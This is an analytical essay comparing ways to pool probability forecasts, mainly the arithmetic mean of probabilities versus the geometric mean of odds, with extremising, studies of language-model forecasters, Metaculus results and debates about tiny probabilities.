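The arithmetic mean came first in both columns, with a large lead over the geometric mean of odds. Its lead was 0.048 for the cloud models, whereas the geometric mean led by 0.006 on Metaculus. Douven gives no error for the 0.048 lead. If the two averages typically differed by 15 percentage points, the lead's standard error over 94 independent questions would be about 0.015, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The order was the same on Douven's main set of 208 questions, many of which resolved before some models' training ended. On that set, the cloud models scored 0.254 with the arithmetic mean and 0.287 with the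 geometric mean of odds.

But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than any entry in the table and better than any of the models on its own. The arithmetic mean of all fifteen models scored 0.313 and was on the right side of 50% for only 51% of the questions. When forecasts are this overconfident, the average that stays closer to 50% will usually score better.

On the main set of 208 questions, Manifold's market prices at the start of August 2025 had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the arithmetic mean of the models, so the events were at least partly predictable. Douven's comparison shows which average performs less badly when a panel's forecasts are poorly informed and overconfident, and few people would choose to rely on such a panel.

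### Pairs of better forecasters

The largest comparison, by Peng and colleagues, uses stronger forecasts. They took the forecasts that models submitted to ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026 and kept one version of each model. They then formed 16 overlapping groups, where the models in each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes/no questions. In most groups, the best model had a Brier score between 0.12 and 0.18.

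They then set aside the best model in each group and paired up the others, which made 1,121 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the pooled forecast could match the best model's.

| Pooling rule | Pairs that match or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score | Pairs that do at least as well as both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 6.24% | 30.78% | 65.66% |
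| Geometric mean of odds | 4.64% | 33.45% | 61.46% |
| Learned linear weights | 28.10% | 65.12% | 95.72% |
| Learned log-odds weights | 7.49% | 41.66% | 91.17% |

Neither plain average is clearly ahead. The arithmetic mean matched the best model for 70 pairs and the geometric mean of odds for 52, but the geometric mean came within 5% for 375 pairs and the arithmetic mean for 345. Each average matched the best model for at least one pair in eight of the 16 groups. These differences of 18 and 30 pairs are much less informative than they would be if the pairs were independent, because the same model appears in many pairs and the same events decide many of the scores.

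Counting pairs that pass a threshold is also a rough way to compare two averages. A pair counts if its Brier score falls from 1.06 to 1.04 times the best model's, but not if it falls from 1.5 to 1.1 times. The average difference in Brier score between the two rules would be more useful, but Peng and colleagues don't report it.

They repeated the analysis with groups that shared at least 4,000 questions, which left 97 pairs. This time the arithmetic mean was ahead on all three measures. It matched the best model for 12 pairs (against 7 for the geometric mean of odds), came within 5% of it for 18 (against 14) and did at least as well as both members of the pair for 71 (against 50). In the main analysis, however, the geometric mean did slightly better on calibration, matching the best model for 27.9% of pairs, compared with 24.2% for the arithmetic mean.

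Extremising didn't help here, although it had produced the best score on the Good Judgment questions. Another rule in the study multiplies each forecaster's log odds by 0.56 and adds them, which is the same as extremising the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 1.12. It did worse than the plain geometric mean on all three measures, in both the main and the smaller analysis.

### What the learned weights correct

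In the table for the 1,121 pairs, learned weights made much more difference than the choice between the plain averages. Peng and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on half of the shared questions and tested them on the other half. For forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$ with odds $o_1$ and $o_2$, the two learned rules give a pooled probability $P$ of

$$\text{linear: } P = \min(1,\; w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2), \qquad \text{log-odds: } \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w_1 \ln o_1 + w_2 \ln o_2.$$

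The gap between the linear rule's 28.10% and the log-odds rule's 7.49% is weaker evidence for averaging probabilities than it looks, because the weights don't have to sum to 1, and this affects the two rules very differently.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, for example, were the best pair under both rules in one of the groups that shared at least 4,000 questions. Their linear weights were 0.52 and 0.14, and their log-odds weights were 0.43 and 0.34. If both models give the same forecast, the rules return these probabilities:

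| Both models give | Learned linear weights | Learned log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 84% |

The linear rule lowers every forecast by about a third. The log-odds rule can only pull forecasts towards 50% or push them away from it, so it can't correct two models that both overestimate how often the answer is "yes". To do that, it would need an extra number like the $\delta$ Turner and colleagues used to halve the odds. For this pair, the linear rule scored 0.148, the log-odds rule 0.170 and the best single model 0.177.

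ForecastBench's combination questions may explain part of the problem. These ask about two events and have four parts: both happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Exactly one of the four resolves "yes", so a model that treats each part as an ordinary yes/no question will give probabilities that are too high.

The fitted weights support this reading. In the nine groups with at least one model from 2024 or earlier, the linear weights of the best pair summed to between 0.66 and 0.80. In the seven groups made up only of models from 2025 and 2026, they summed to between 0.99 and 1.06, so there was almost no general overestimate to correct. In four groups, the learned linear rule beat the best single model and the learned log-odds rule did not, and only one of those four was among the seven groups of newer models. The large gap between 28.10% and 7.49% therefore seems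 to come mostly from the linear rule's ability to lower all forecasts, and it doesn't show that probabilities are a better scale for averaging than log odds.

Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the gains. They recalibrated each weaker model separately, by stretching and shifting its log odds. The best recalibrated model matched the best pair in only two of the 16 groups, which suggests that pooling adds something beyond recalibration. But they picked the best pair after seeing the test results, and a group had as many as 136 pairs but at most 17 single models, so some of the best pairs will have won by luck. A better check would be to add the same shift to the log-odds rule and compare it with the linear rule on every pair.

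The learned weights may also look a little better than they would on new events. In the main analysis, Peng and colleagues split the questions at random, so parts of the same combination question could end up in both halves.

Douven's learned weights also did better than the plain averages, for a similar reason. Douven fitted a logistic regression to 160 earlier questions. The regression multiplies each model's probability by a weight, adds the results, and treats the sum as log odds. On the 94 later questions, it scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the arithmetic mean of all fifteen models and 0.264 for a small neural network.

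Nine of the fifteen weights in the regression were negative, so a higher forecast from those models lowered the pooled probability. The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy, but tended to be greater if the model's errors were unlike those of the others. Douven takes this as evidence that the regression uses differences between the models instead of picking out the best few. However, the regression did better than the arithmetic mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so a few large improvements must account for its lead.

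Answering 50% every time would have achieved most of the same improvement, since that scores 0.25. A formula based on two models came even closer to the regression's score, with 0.243 on the 94 questions. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log odds. Because the difference always lies between −1 and 1, the formula's forecasts stay between 27% and 73%. The gain from learning therefore came largely from avoiding extreme forecasts.

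### Five runs of one agent

Forecasters who use language models often run the same system several times and average the results. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this with an agent, a program in which a language model works in steps and chooses what to look up next. The agent could take up to ten steps per question, and after each one it updated its probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against the event.

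The test used 400 questions from ForecastBench's October and November 2025 rounds. The agent searched the web in 2026, so Murphy filtered out pages with information from after those rounds. A second model checked a sample of the search results that passed the filters and flagged 1.5% as containing such information.

Runs of the same agent can disagree considerably if they find different evidence. For example, in another set of questions, Murphy asked whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The average probability from five runs was 57%, but one run gave only 28% because it had found that the site used static map images, which would take a long time to replace. The name didn't appear in time.

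On the 400 questions, averaging the log odds of the five runs gave what Murphy calls "a small boost" over averaging their probabilities. Murphy shows the scores only in a graph. In the appendix, Murphy is more cautious, writing that averaging log odds is not consistently better and that the preference for it is empirical.

Murphy suggests two reasons for the gain. The first is that averaging log odds keeps the pooled forecast further from 50% when the runs agree. The second is that a failed run, for example one with a network problem, counts as a forecast of 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the arithmetic mean is 86%, while the geometric mean of odds is 91%. This second advantage has little to do with combining opinions, since both averages would be 95% if the failed run were left out.

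Murphy also tried pulling the average log odds back towards 50% when the runs disagreed. On the other questions, not pulling it back at all worked best, which suggests that these forecasts were much less overconfident than those in Douven's study. In preliminary tests, Murphy gave the reasoning from all five runs to another language model and asked it for a final forecast, which did worse than the arithmetic mean.

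The agent can't submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%, so a single run can't move the average log odds very far, which limits how much the two averages can differ. The runs may also be close together. When the agent could see the market's forecast and kept its written summary, the standard deviation between runs on market questions was typically about three percentage points. With so little disagreement, the two averages are usually almost the same. Murphy withheld the market forecasts when comparing the two averages, so the runs in that comparison probably differed more.

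### Why the results differ

The three direct comparisons differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Forecasts pooled | Web search | Quality of the forecasts | Better plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douven | Five or ten different models | No | All models worse than always saying 50% | Arithmetic mean, by a wide margin |
| Peng and colleagues | Two different models | Varied | Best model usually between 0.12 and 0.18 | Depends on the measure |
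| Murphy | Five runs of one agent | Yes | Pooled forecasts about 0.14 on dataset questions | Geometric mean of odds, slightly |

The geometric mean of odds did better as the forecasts improved, but three studies are too few to tell whether the better forecasts were the reason. Murphy's forecasts came from a better-informed system than Douven's, but they also came from repeated runs of one model, which would make them more alike. Search could make each forecast more accurate, and it could also make the forecasts more alike by leading all the runs to the same facts.

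The number of forecasts matters too. One overconfident model has half the weight in a pair but a tenth in a panel of ten. Peng and colleagues tried pools of up to five models but found that adding models brought no steady improvement. They also cite 2026 work by Matthew Aitchison and colleagues, which found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker models can add more if their forecasts are different. If the leading models also give similar probabilities, the choice of average will matter less for a panel of them than for one that mixes strong and weak models.

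These results give reason to doubt that the geometric mean generally works better, as it did on Metaculus. The arithmetic mean can do much better on poor forecasts, and neither average had a large advantage on the better forecasts in the other two studies. Someone who has the same models' forecasts on past questions can use them to measure and correct the models' errors. In these studies, such corrections improved the scores more than switching between the plain averages did.

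## Why does the geometric mean of odds win on some data and lose on other data?

The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean of probabilities on the Good Judgment and Metaculus questions, but lost clearly in Douven's test of language models. Mennen suggested to Sevilla that it won on the first two because it gives more extreme forecasts than the arithmetic mean, and the human crowds were underconfident. Any rule that moved their pooled forecasts away from 50% would have scored better, so these wins may not be evidence of any special advantage in averaging log odds. By the same reasoning, the geometric mean should lose when the forecasts are overconfident.

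### Is the geometric mean just more extreme?

Averaging log odds gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities when all the forecasts lie on the same side of 50%, though Mennen wrote that it always does. Below 50%, log odds rise more and more slowly as the probability grows, so the average of the log odds is lower than the log odds of the average probability. Above 50%, log odds rise faster and faster, so the average of the log odds is higher.

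The claim can fail when forecasts lie on both sides of 50%. Forecasts of 1%, 90% and 90% have an arithmetic mean of 60%. Their odds are 1/99, 9 and 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 48%. The geometric mean is closer to 50% than the arithmetic mean is, and on the other side of it. Extremising can't turn one average into the other, because multiplying log odds by a positive factor never moves a forecast across 50%.

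However, Mennen's explanation only requires the claim to hold on most questions. It also implies that averaging log odds should no longer do better once each average is extremised by its best factor. Sevilla tested this on Metaculus questions with factors from 1 to 3, in steps of 0.05. With the best factors, the two averages had identical Brier scores, but averaging log odds still had the better log score.

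In Sevilla's later analysis of 899 Metaculus questions, the extremizing factors that roughly minimised the log score with recency weights were 1.55 for the geometric mean of odds and 1.60 for the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Without weights, they were 1.50 and 1.60.

| Lead of the geometric mean of odds | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Recency-weighted, neither average extremised | 0.006 | 0.022 |
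| Recency-weighted, both extremised | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Unweighted, neither average extremised | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| Unweighted, both extremised | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Extremising both averages removed about three quarters of the geometric mean's lead on the log score and more than 80% of its lead on the Brier score. Mennen's explanation therefore seems to account for most, but perhaps not all, of the Metaculus result. Sevilla took the remaining lead on the log score as a sign that averaging log odds helps when some forecasts are extreme, since the log score is more sensitive to such forecasts.

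Sevilla fitted the extremising factors to the same questions used to score them, so the extremised scores overstate how well the factors would do on new questions. The comparison between the two averages is still fairly even, because each had one number to fit. Turner and colleagues used separate questions for fitting and also found that averaging log odds did slightly better after they recalibrated both averages, though with wide uncertainty. The choice of average therefore matters little to someone who can estimate a correction from past questions. Otherwise, using the geometric mean of odds makes part of the correction automatically, which helps if the crowd's forecast needs to be more extreme.

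### Why pooled forecasts can be too close to 50%

Baron, Mellers and colleagues give two reasons for extremising in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that random error pulls the arithmetic mean towards 50%, though arguably not the average of log odds. The second, which applies to the arithmetic mean, the median and the average of log odds, is that forecasters know they lack some of the relevant information, so they sensibly stay closer to 50% than they would with all of it. The group as a whole has more information than any member, so its pooled forecast should be more confident.

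For example, suppose ten people start at 50%, each finds a different piece of independent evidence, and each moves to 60%. Every average of their forecasts is 60%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so all ten together justify odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%.

Under the first reason, the arithmetic mean would need more extremising than the average of log odds. On Metaculus, the best extremising factors for the two were close, which suggests that most of the underconfidence came from something that affects both averages, such as the second reason or individual forecasters being too cautious.

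A pooled forecast can be underconfident even if every member of the crowd is calibrated. In the earlier example, two forecasters start at 50% and one privately learns something that justifies 90%. The arithmetic mean then rises only to 70%, and the geometric mean of odds only to 75%.

In the simulation of a drifting probability from the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the later forecasters know everything the earlier ones knew. The forecasters were calibrated, and averaging log odds won without extremising. The simulation's author thought extremising would make no sense here because the forecasters' information overlaps as much as possible.

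That seems wrong, since the best forecast in the two-person example is further from 50% than either average. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, prove a similar result for the probit average, which is closely related to the log-odds average. In their model, if forecasters have different amounts of information, moving the average slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. The simulation therefore shows that averaging log odds can win even when forecasters aren't underconfident, but it doesn't refute the broader explanation that the arithmetic mean loses because it is too close to 50%.

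### Shared and independent evidence

How far a pooled forecast should move depends on where the forecasters started and how much of their evidence they share. Suppose two experts both report 25%, in an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*:

| Starting probability | Evidence behind the two reports | Correct pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent | 10% |
| 10% | Independent | 50% |
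| 50% or 10% | The same | 25% |

When two experts both report 25%, the right combined probability depends on where they started and whether they used the same evidence. If both started at 50%, each found evidence that divides the odds by three. Together, two independent pieces of evidence divide the odds by nine, which gives 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence that multiplies the odds by three, and two independent pieces give 50%. If both experts relied on the same evidence, the second report adds nothing. Both averages return 25% in every case, because neither depends on the starting probability or the overlap in evidence.

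One formula covers all three cases. Let $\ell_0$ be the log odds of the starting probability and $\bar\ell$ the average of the forecasters' log odds. The pooled log odds are

$$\ell = \ell_0 + d\,(\bar\ell - \ell_0).$$

The correct factor $d$ is $n$ if $n$ calibrated forecasters have independent evidence, and 1 if they all have the same evidence. When the starting probability is 50%, $\ell_0$ is zero and the formula becomes ordinary extremising.

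Forecasts based on different data are not necessarily independent in the sense that justifies multiplying their odds. A reader of the essay imagined two people who each draw a large sample from an urn, see that about a quarter of the balls are black, and report a 25% chance that the next ball will be black. The correct pooled forecast is about 25%, whatever they believed before drawing. Mennen replied that their samples are not independent in the required sense, because both people can expect to see roughly the same share of black balls.

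*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* describes two doctors who each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, one after seeing a scan and the other after seeing a blood test. Someone who had seen both good results should be more than 90% confident. If the tests are independent given the patient's health, the combined probability is 98.8% if the patient had a 50% chance of being healthy before the tests, and 95.3% if that chance was 80%.

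*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) measures extremeness from the starting probability instead of from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain counts as more extreme than a 30% forecast. The geometric mean of odds pushes forecasts below 50% towards zero, even when the evidence points the other way. If two forecasters in Phoenix give 20% and 40%, the arithmetic mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 29%. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is 60%, so the geometric mean moves slightly in the wrong direction.

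They also show that extremising can be a mistake. Suppose two people think every possible rate of heads for a bent coin is equally likely, and each sees two tosses. One sees two heads and gives a 75% chance of heads on the next toss. The other sees one head and one tail and gives 50%. If they saw four different tosses, three were heads and the correct forecast is 66.7%. If they saw one toss in common, there were three tosses, two of them heads, and the correct forecast is 60%. The arithmetic mean is 62.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 63.4%, so the right adjustment to either is away from the starting 50% in the first case and towards it in the second.

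In the first case, the exact rule is an extremised arithmetic mean, which multiplies the distance between the arithmetic mean and the starting probability by 4/3. Lichtendahl and colleagues derive this rule for any number of people who hold only private evidence of this kind. So even when a crowd's forecasts need extremising, log odds are not always the right scale.

### How large should the factor be?

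Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model the evidence about an event as a pool of many small pieces, some for it and some against. Each forecaster sees part of the pool. If $N$ forecasters each see a share $\delta$ of it, and any two have a proportion $\lambda$ of their evidence in common, the correct factor for the average probit is

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{(N-1)\lambda + 1}.$$

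For ten forecasters who each see a tenth of the evidence, the formula gives:

| Evidence any two forecasters share | Factor | A pooled 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 28% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 16% |
| 10% | 7.3 | 0.007% |

Forecasters rarely know which row describes them, so Satopää and colleagues estimate the overlap in evidence from the forecasts, without using past outcomes. In their model, well-informed people give forecasts further from 50%, and people who share most of their evidence give similar forecasts. They tried the method on 123 questions that 44 Good Judgment superforecasters had answered. The method's Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the arithmetic mean. Only 23 of the events occurred, so a few surprises could have changed the ranking.

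The model also helps explain why forecasts from teams of superforecasters usually need little extremising. Team members know a lot and share it, so each forecast already reflects most of the group's information. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also appeared to need less extremising. This fits the model only if experts also have more evidence in common, because for a fixed overlap in evidence, the extremising factor increases with how much each forecaster knows.

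Neyman and Roughgarden take a different approach in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). Instead of estimating the overlap, they look for a factor that gives the best guarantee in the worst case. An imaginary adversary decides what each expert knows, subject to Neyman's condition of diminishing returns, which Ord's card example violates. For $n$ experts, the best factor is

$$d = \frac{n\left(\sqrt{3n^2-3n+1}-2\right)}{n^2-n-1}.$$

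This is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and approaches $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, as the number grows.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. Someone who knew everything the experts know would have a lower squared error than someone who knew only the starting probability. With 100 experts, the extremised average is guaranteed to achieve only about 2.6% of that improvement, compared with 1.9% for the plain average. Real crowds can do far better. The theorem also applies to averages of the forecasts themselves, not of their log odds, and assumes that the pooler knows the starting probability.

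Sevilla nevertheless applied the factor to average log odds on the 899 Metaculus questions, with recency weights. Pushing the forecasts away from 50% gave a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.351, almost exactly as good as the factor Sevilla had fitted in hindsight. Pushing them away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", did better still, with scores of 0.106 and 0.340. The starting point can change the direction of the correction. With the factor of 1.73, a pooled forecast of 40% becomes 33% when pushed away from 50%, but 43% when pushed away from 36%.

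Based on these results, Sevilla tentatively recommended extremising, but was more hesitant about using a historical starting point. The 36% came from the same questions that Sevilla scored, although the rate seemed fairly stable over time. Neyman was more cautious, and told Sevilla that it wasn't clear what the starting probability means for a real crowd and that the extremising factor should ultimately come from data. Neyman also suspected that the factor should be smaller when the forecasts are closer together, because the experts then probably share more information.

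### Can anyone choose the factor in advance?

In the Good Judgment study of 69 questions, plausible factors ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. A pooled forecast of 10% would become 7% with the lowest factor and 0.02% with the highest.

Simon M tried an extremizing factor of 2.5 on the 847 Metaculus questions. With recency weights, it slightly improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. This can happen because the log score penalizes confident misses more heavily. For example, the factor lowers a pooled forecast of 5% to 0.06%. If the event happens, this change worsens the log score by as much as it would improve it over 86 such forecasts where the event doesn't happen. For the Brier score, it would take about 38.

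At Neyman's suggestion, Sevilla tried an extremising factor of 1.5, and the extremised forecast performed better on both the full set and the latest 330 questions. Sevilla concluded that recommending one fixed factor had been a mistake, and advised people to study which factors would have worked on past questions from the same community.

Simon M objected that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so finding one is little evidence that it will improve future forecasts. The Metaculus crowd's underconfidence fell from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards, so a factor chosen from the whole record would correct an error that had largely disappeared. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did well on the 899 questions, but this doesn't refute the objection, because some of those questions come from the earlier period.

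Sevilla replied that a crowd's confidence probably changes gradually, and proposed using the extremising factor that would have worked best on the last 100 resolved questions. Sevilla gave this method about a 70% chance of beating the plain geometric mean of odds on the next 100. When Simon M tested it on roughly the last 200 questions, it scored only marginally better than the plain geometric mean. Simon M thought this was too little to support the 70% estimate and offered to bet.

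A short record can easily mislead. If the true probability of each event is 90%, moving the forecast from 90% to 95% will improve the score about nine times out of ten, but it makes the expected score worse. The losses come from events that don't happen, and a few dozen questions may include too few of them to reveal the mistake.

Simon M also argued that extremising makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's forecasts, as they can on Metaculus for most of the time a question is open. The model of overlapping evidence supports this, because someone who has moved towards the crowd's forecast has already taken other people's evidence into account, and extremising would count some of it twice. An extremising factor estimated from people who worked alone could therefore be much too large for a site that shows the crowd's forecast.

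### Are the language models simply overconfident?

Overconfidence would explain why the arithmetic mean won in Douven's study, and Douven's data fit this explanation well. It is still an inference, because nobody appears to have tested it by comparing the two averages, each with its best factor, on language models' forecasts.

The arithmetic mean of all Douven's models gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one only 49.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When forecasts contain no information about the outcome, any departure from 50% worsens the expected Brier score. If the cloud models' forecasts contained none, their scores of 0.312 for the arithmetic mean and 0.360 for the geometric mean of odds imply that the two averages were typically about 25 and 33 percentage points away from 50%. Moving both averages most of the way to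 50% would bring both scores close to 0.25 and remove most of the gap between them.

Overconfidence does not always count against the geometric mean of odds, because the overlap in evidence matters too. Tammet and colleagues show that if forecasters exaggerate their log odds by some factor, the correct adjustment divides by that factor. For two forecasters who start at 50%, the right factor for their average log odds is:

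| | Each report is calibrated | Each report doubles the justified log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 2 | 1 |
| The same evidence | 1 | 0.5 |

Language models learn from much of the same text, so several of them may make the same overconfident mistake. That would put them closer to the bottom right of the table, where the pooled forecast should move towards 50%. The study by Peng and colleagues gives some support to this. Slight extremising made the geometric mean worse, and the learned log-odds weights for one pair of models pulled that pair's forecasts towards 50%.

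Better systems may not have the same problem. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten forecasts for each question. The arithmetic mean of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140, and discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging gave 0.1142. If a few very overconfident runs had made the average much worse, discarding them should have improved the score. The comparison doesn't include the geometric mean of odds, but it suggests that the choice of average matters less for this system than for Douven's panel.

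Even when models have no track record, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities never gets a worse Brier score than copying a random model would get on average, as Murphy also notes. The geometric mean of odds lacks this guarantee, so one overconfident model can worsen its score much more. Suppose one model gives an event 99.9%, another gives 50%, and the event doesn't happen. The models' Brier scores average 0.62. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities scores 0.56, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 97% and scores 0.94.

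## Which average should be used for very small probabilities?

Most of the questions researchers have scored had sensible forecasts well above zero, so past scores give little help in choosing an average for very small probabilities. For risks of 1 in 1,000 or less, the two averages can differ by a factor of ten or more, and people use such estimates to decide how much to spend on prevention. The dispute has relied on examples and on arguments about what experts mean when they report a tiny probability and how well anyone can judge one.

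### A sure 10 or a chance of 500

When Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as a default, Ord replied with a choice between two options. One is worth 10 for certain. The other is worth 500 with some probability and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice if that probability is above 2%. One expert puts it at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean favours the gamble and the geometric mean of odds favours the sure 10. Ord then lowered the second expert's estimate and raised the prize, with the first expert still at 10%:

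| Second expert's estimate | Prize | Expected value, arithmetic mean | Expected value, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 25 | 5.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 500 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 1 in a billion | 500,000 | 25,000 | 5.3 |
| 0 | Any | 5% of the prize | 0 |

In the third row, the geometric mean still favours the sure 10 over a prize of 500,000, even though one of the two experts gives a 10% chance of winning it. Ord called this "crazy". In the last row, one expert gives a probability of zero, which makes the gamble worthless however large the prize is.

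The geometric mean implies a chance that each expert is the one who is right. In the first row, the pooled probability of 1.04% corresponds to a 9.5% chance that the first expert is right and a 90.5% chance that the second is. In the third row, the first expert's chance falls to about 1 in 9,500, yet the gamble in that row is worth taking if that chance is above 1 in 5,000. Someone who follows the geometric mean must therefore be almost certain that the first expert is wrong, and the only reason is that the second expert gave a very small probability.

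Sevilla was not fully persuaded, and later argued that the best estimate of a probability should not depend on the decision it is used for. That seems right, since we need a probability before we can calculate an expected value. Ord's example supports the arithmetic mean only if we think the first expert has a reasonable chance of being right, which is the mixture assumption again. But the example also shows that when the stakes are high, even a weak version of that assumption is enough to favor the arithmetic mean.

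Linch Zhang, another participant in the discussion, gave an example in which three equally trusted sources estimate the chance that a particular problem will close an organisation within ten years. Their estimates are 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 3.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. Organisations are much more likely than 0.1% to close for other reasons, so a manager who saw only that figure would probably not investigate further. Zhang thought this too cavalier when one of the three sources puts the risk at 10%.

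A very low estimate doesn't always rest on strong evidence, so the geometric mean can't be defended by assuming that it does and that the estimate therefore deserves its influence. How much evidence lies behind an estimate depends on how far it is from the starting probability, which is already tiny for many rare events. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. The first gives every possible sequence the same probability, about 1 in a million. The second gives 10% to one particular sequence and spreads the rest evenly. For that sequence, the first expert's estimate is what anyone who knew nothing would say, while the second expert claims to know something remarkable. The geometric mean of odds gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 3,100, and the arithmetic mean gives it 5%.

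### When the high estimate is the mistake

Sevilla's argument for the geometric mean starts with an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with privileged information who gives it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The insider's choice between those two figures should matter, but it hardly affects the arithmetic mean. Mennen objected that this example assumes the insider knows more, in which case the insider should get more weight. Sevilla replied that ignoring the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would be a mistake even if both forecasters were equally well informed.

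The arithmetic mean also can never be lower than the highest estimate divided by the number of forecasters. If one member of a panel of 20 says 10%, the mean is at least 0.5%, even if the other 19 have excellent evidence that the event is practically impossible. The same panel can average 1 in a million only if nobody's estimate is above 1 in 50,000. A large panel will often include someone who misread the question or who writes "1%" to mean "very unlikely", and that one estimate can determine the order of magnitude of the mean.

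The geometric mean works best when forecasters have the same information and their errors multiply the true figure by a random factor. Suppose a risk is really 1 in 10,000, and each forecaster is equally likely to overstate it tenfold or understate it tenfold. Forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 have a geometric mean of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. Their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000, which is five times too high. Asking more people makes the geometric mean more accurate but leaves the arithmetic mean five times too high, because an overstatement adds far more to the sum than an understatement takes away.

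A reader of Mennen's essay made the same objection with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, which is correct, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a very good investment. Someone else replied that a person combining forecasts who knows the odds are well established should not use a plain average, and gave a second case with the same ten numbers in which the tenth person is right. The ten people are asked whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within the next 12 months. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

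| | Pooled probability | If the lottery odds are right | If the database search is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 1 in 100 | A million times too high | 10 times too low |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 20 million | 5 times too high | 2 million times too low |
| Median | 1 in 100 million | Correct | 10 million times too low |

The ten numbers alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The geometric mean is close in the first case but useless in the second. The arithmetic mean is a poor estimate in both, but it avoids a disastrous underestimate in the second. Someone guarding against a catastrophe may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real threat. But someone who has to rank hundreds of unlikely threats can't treat them all as 1 in 100 just because one person in ten does.

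### Do serious forecasters disagree this much?

Ord imagined two surveyors who estimate the chance that a holiday rental will collapse tonight, one at 50% and the other at 1 in 10 trillion. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3 million. Given those two estimates, Ord would not sleep there. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who took part in the discussion, answered that two roughly calibrated people would almost never disagree by that much. If they did, either one of them knew something decisive, like a person who has already seen how a coin landed, or something had gone badly wrong. If the surveyor with the tiny estimate was willing to bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would give that estimate great weight and use the geometric mean. Sempere accepted that the arithmetic mean could be more robust for experts picked at random, any of whom might be catastrophically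 wrong.

Another reader thought both surveyors' figures were absurd. Even buildings that engineers consider unsound usually stand for years, so a 50% chance of collapse in a single night makes sense only for a building that is visibly falling down. This reader would have checked how often rentals collapse before applying any formula.

Ord answered with the point about scientific experts who report the result of a calculation as their own probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had worked out why this is a mistake. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong, and if the chance of that is much greater than the calculated risk, the calculated risk is a poor guide. In symbols, with $A$ for "the argument is sound",

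$$P(\text{event}) = P(\text{event} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{event} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the calculation gives a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 10% if it did. The possible flaw then contributes 0.1%, and the calculated risk is too small to matter. An expert who allowed for this error would report 0.1% instead of 1 in a billion. In Ord's gamble, this correction raises the geometric mean of odds from 0.001% to about 1% but hardly changes the arithmetic mean.

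Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had estimated the chance that another machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, would create particles called strangelets that could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* lists some of their upper bounds, including 2 in 10 billion under one set of assumptions and 2 in 100,000 under another. Pooling either figure with a second estimate of 1% gives an arithmetic mean of about 0.5%, but the geometric mean is about 300 times higher with the larger figure than with the smaller one. The physicists also at first described a risk of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error", although with eight billion people alive that risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

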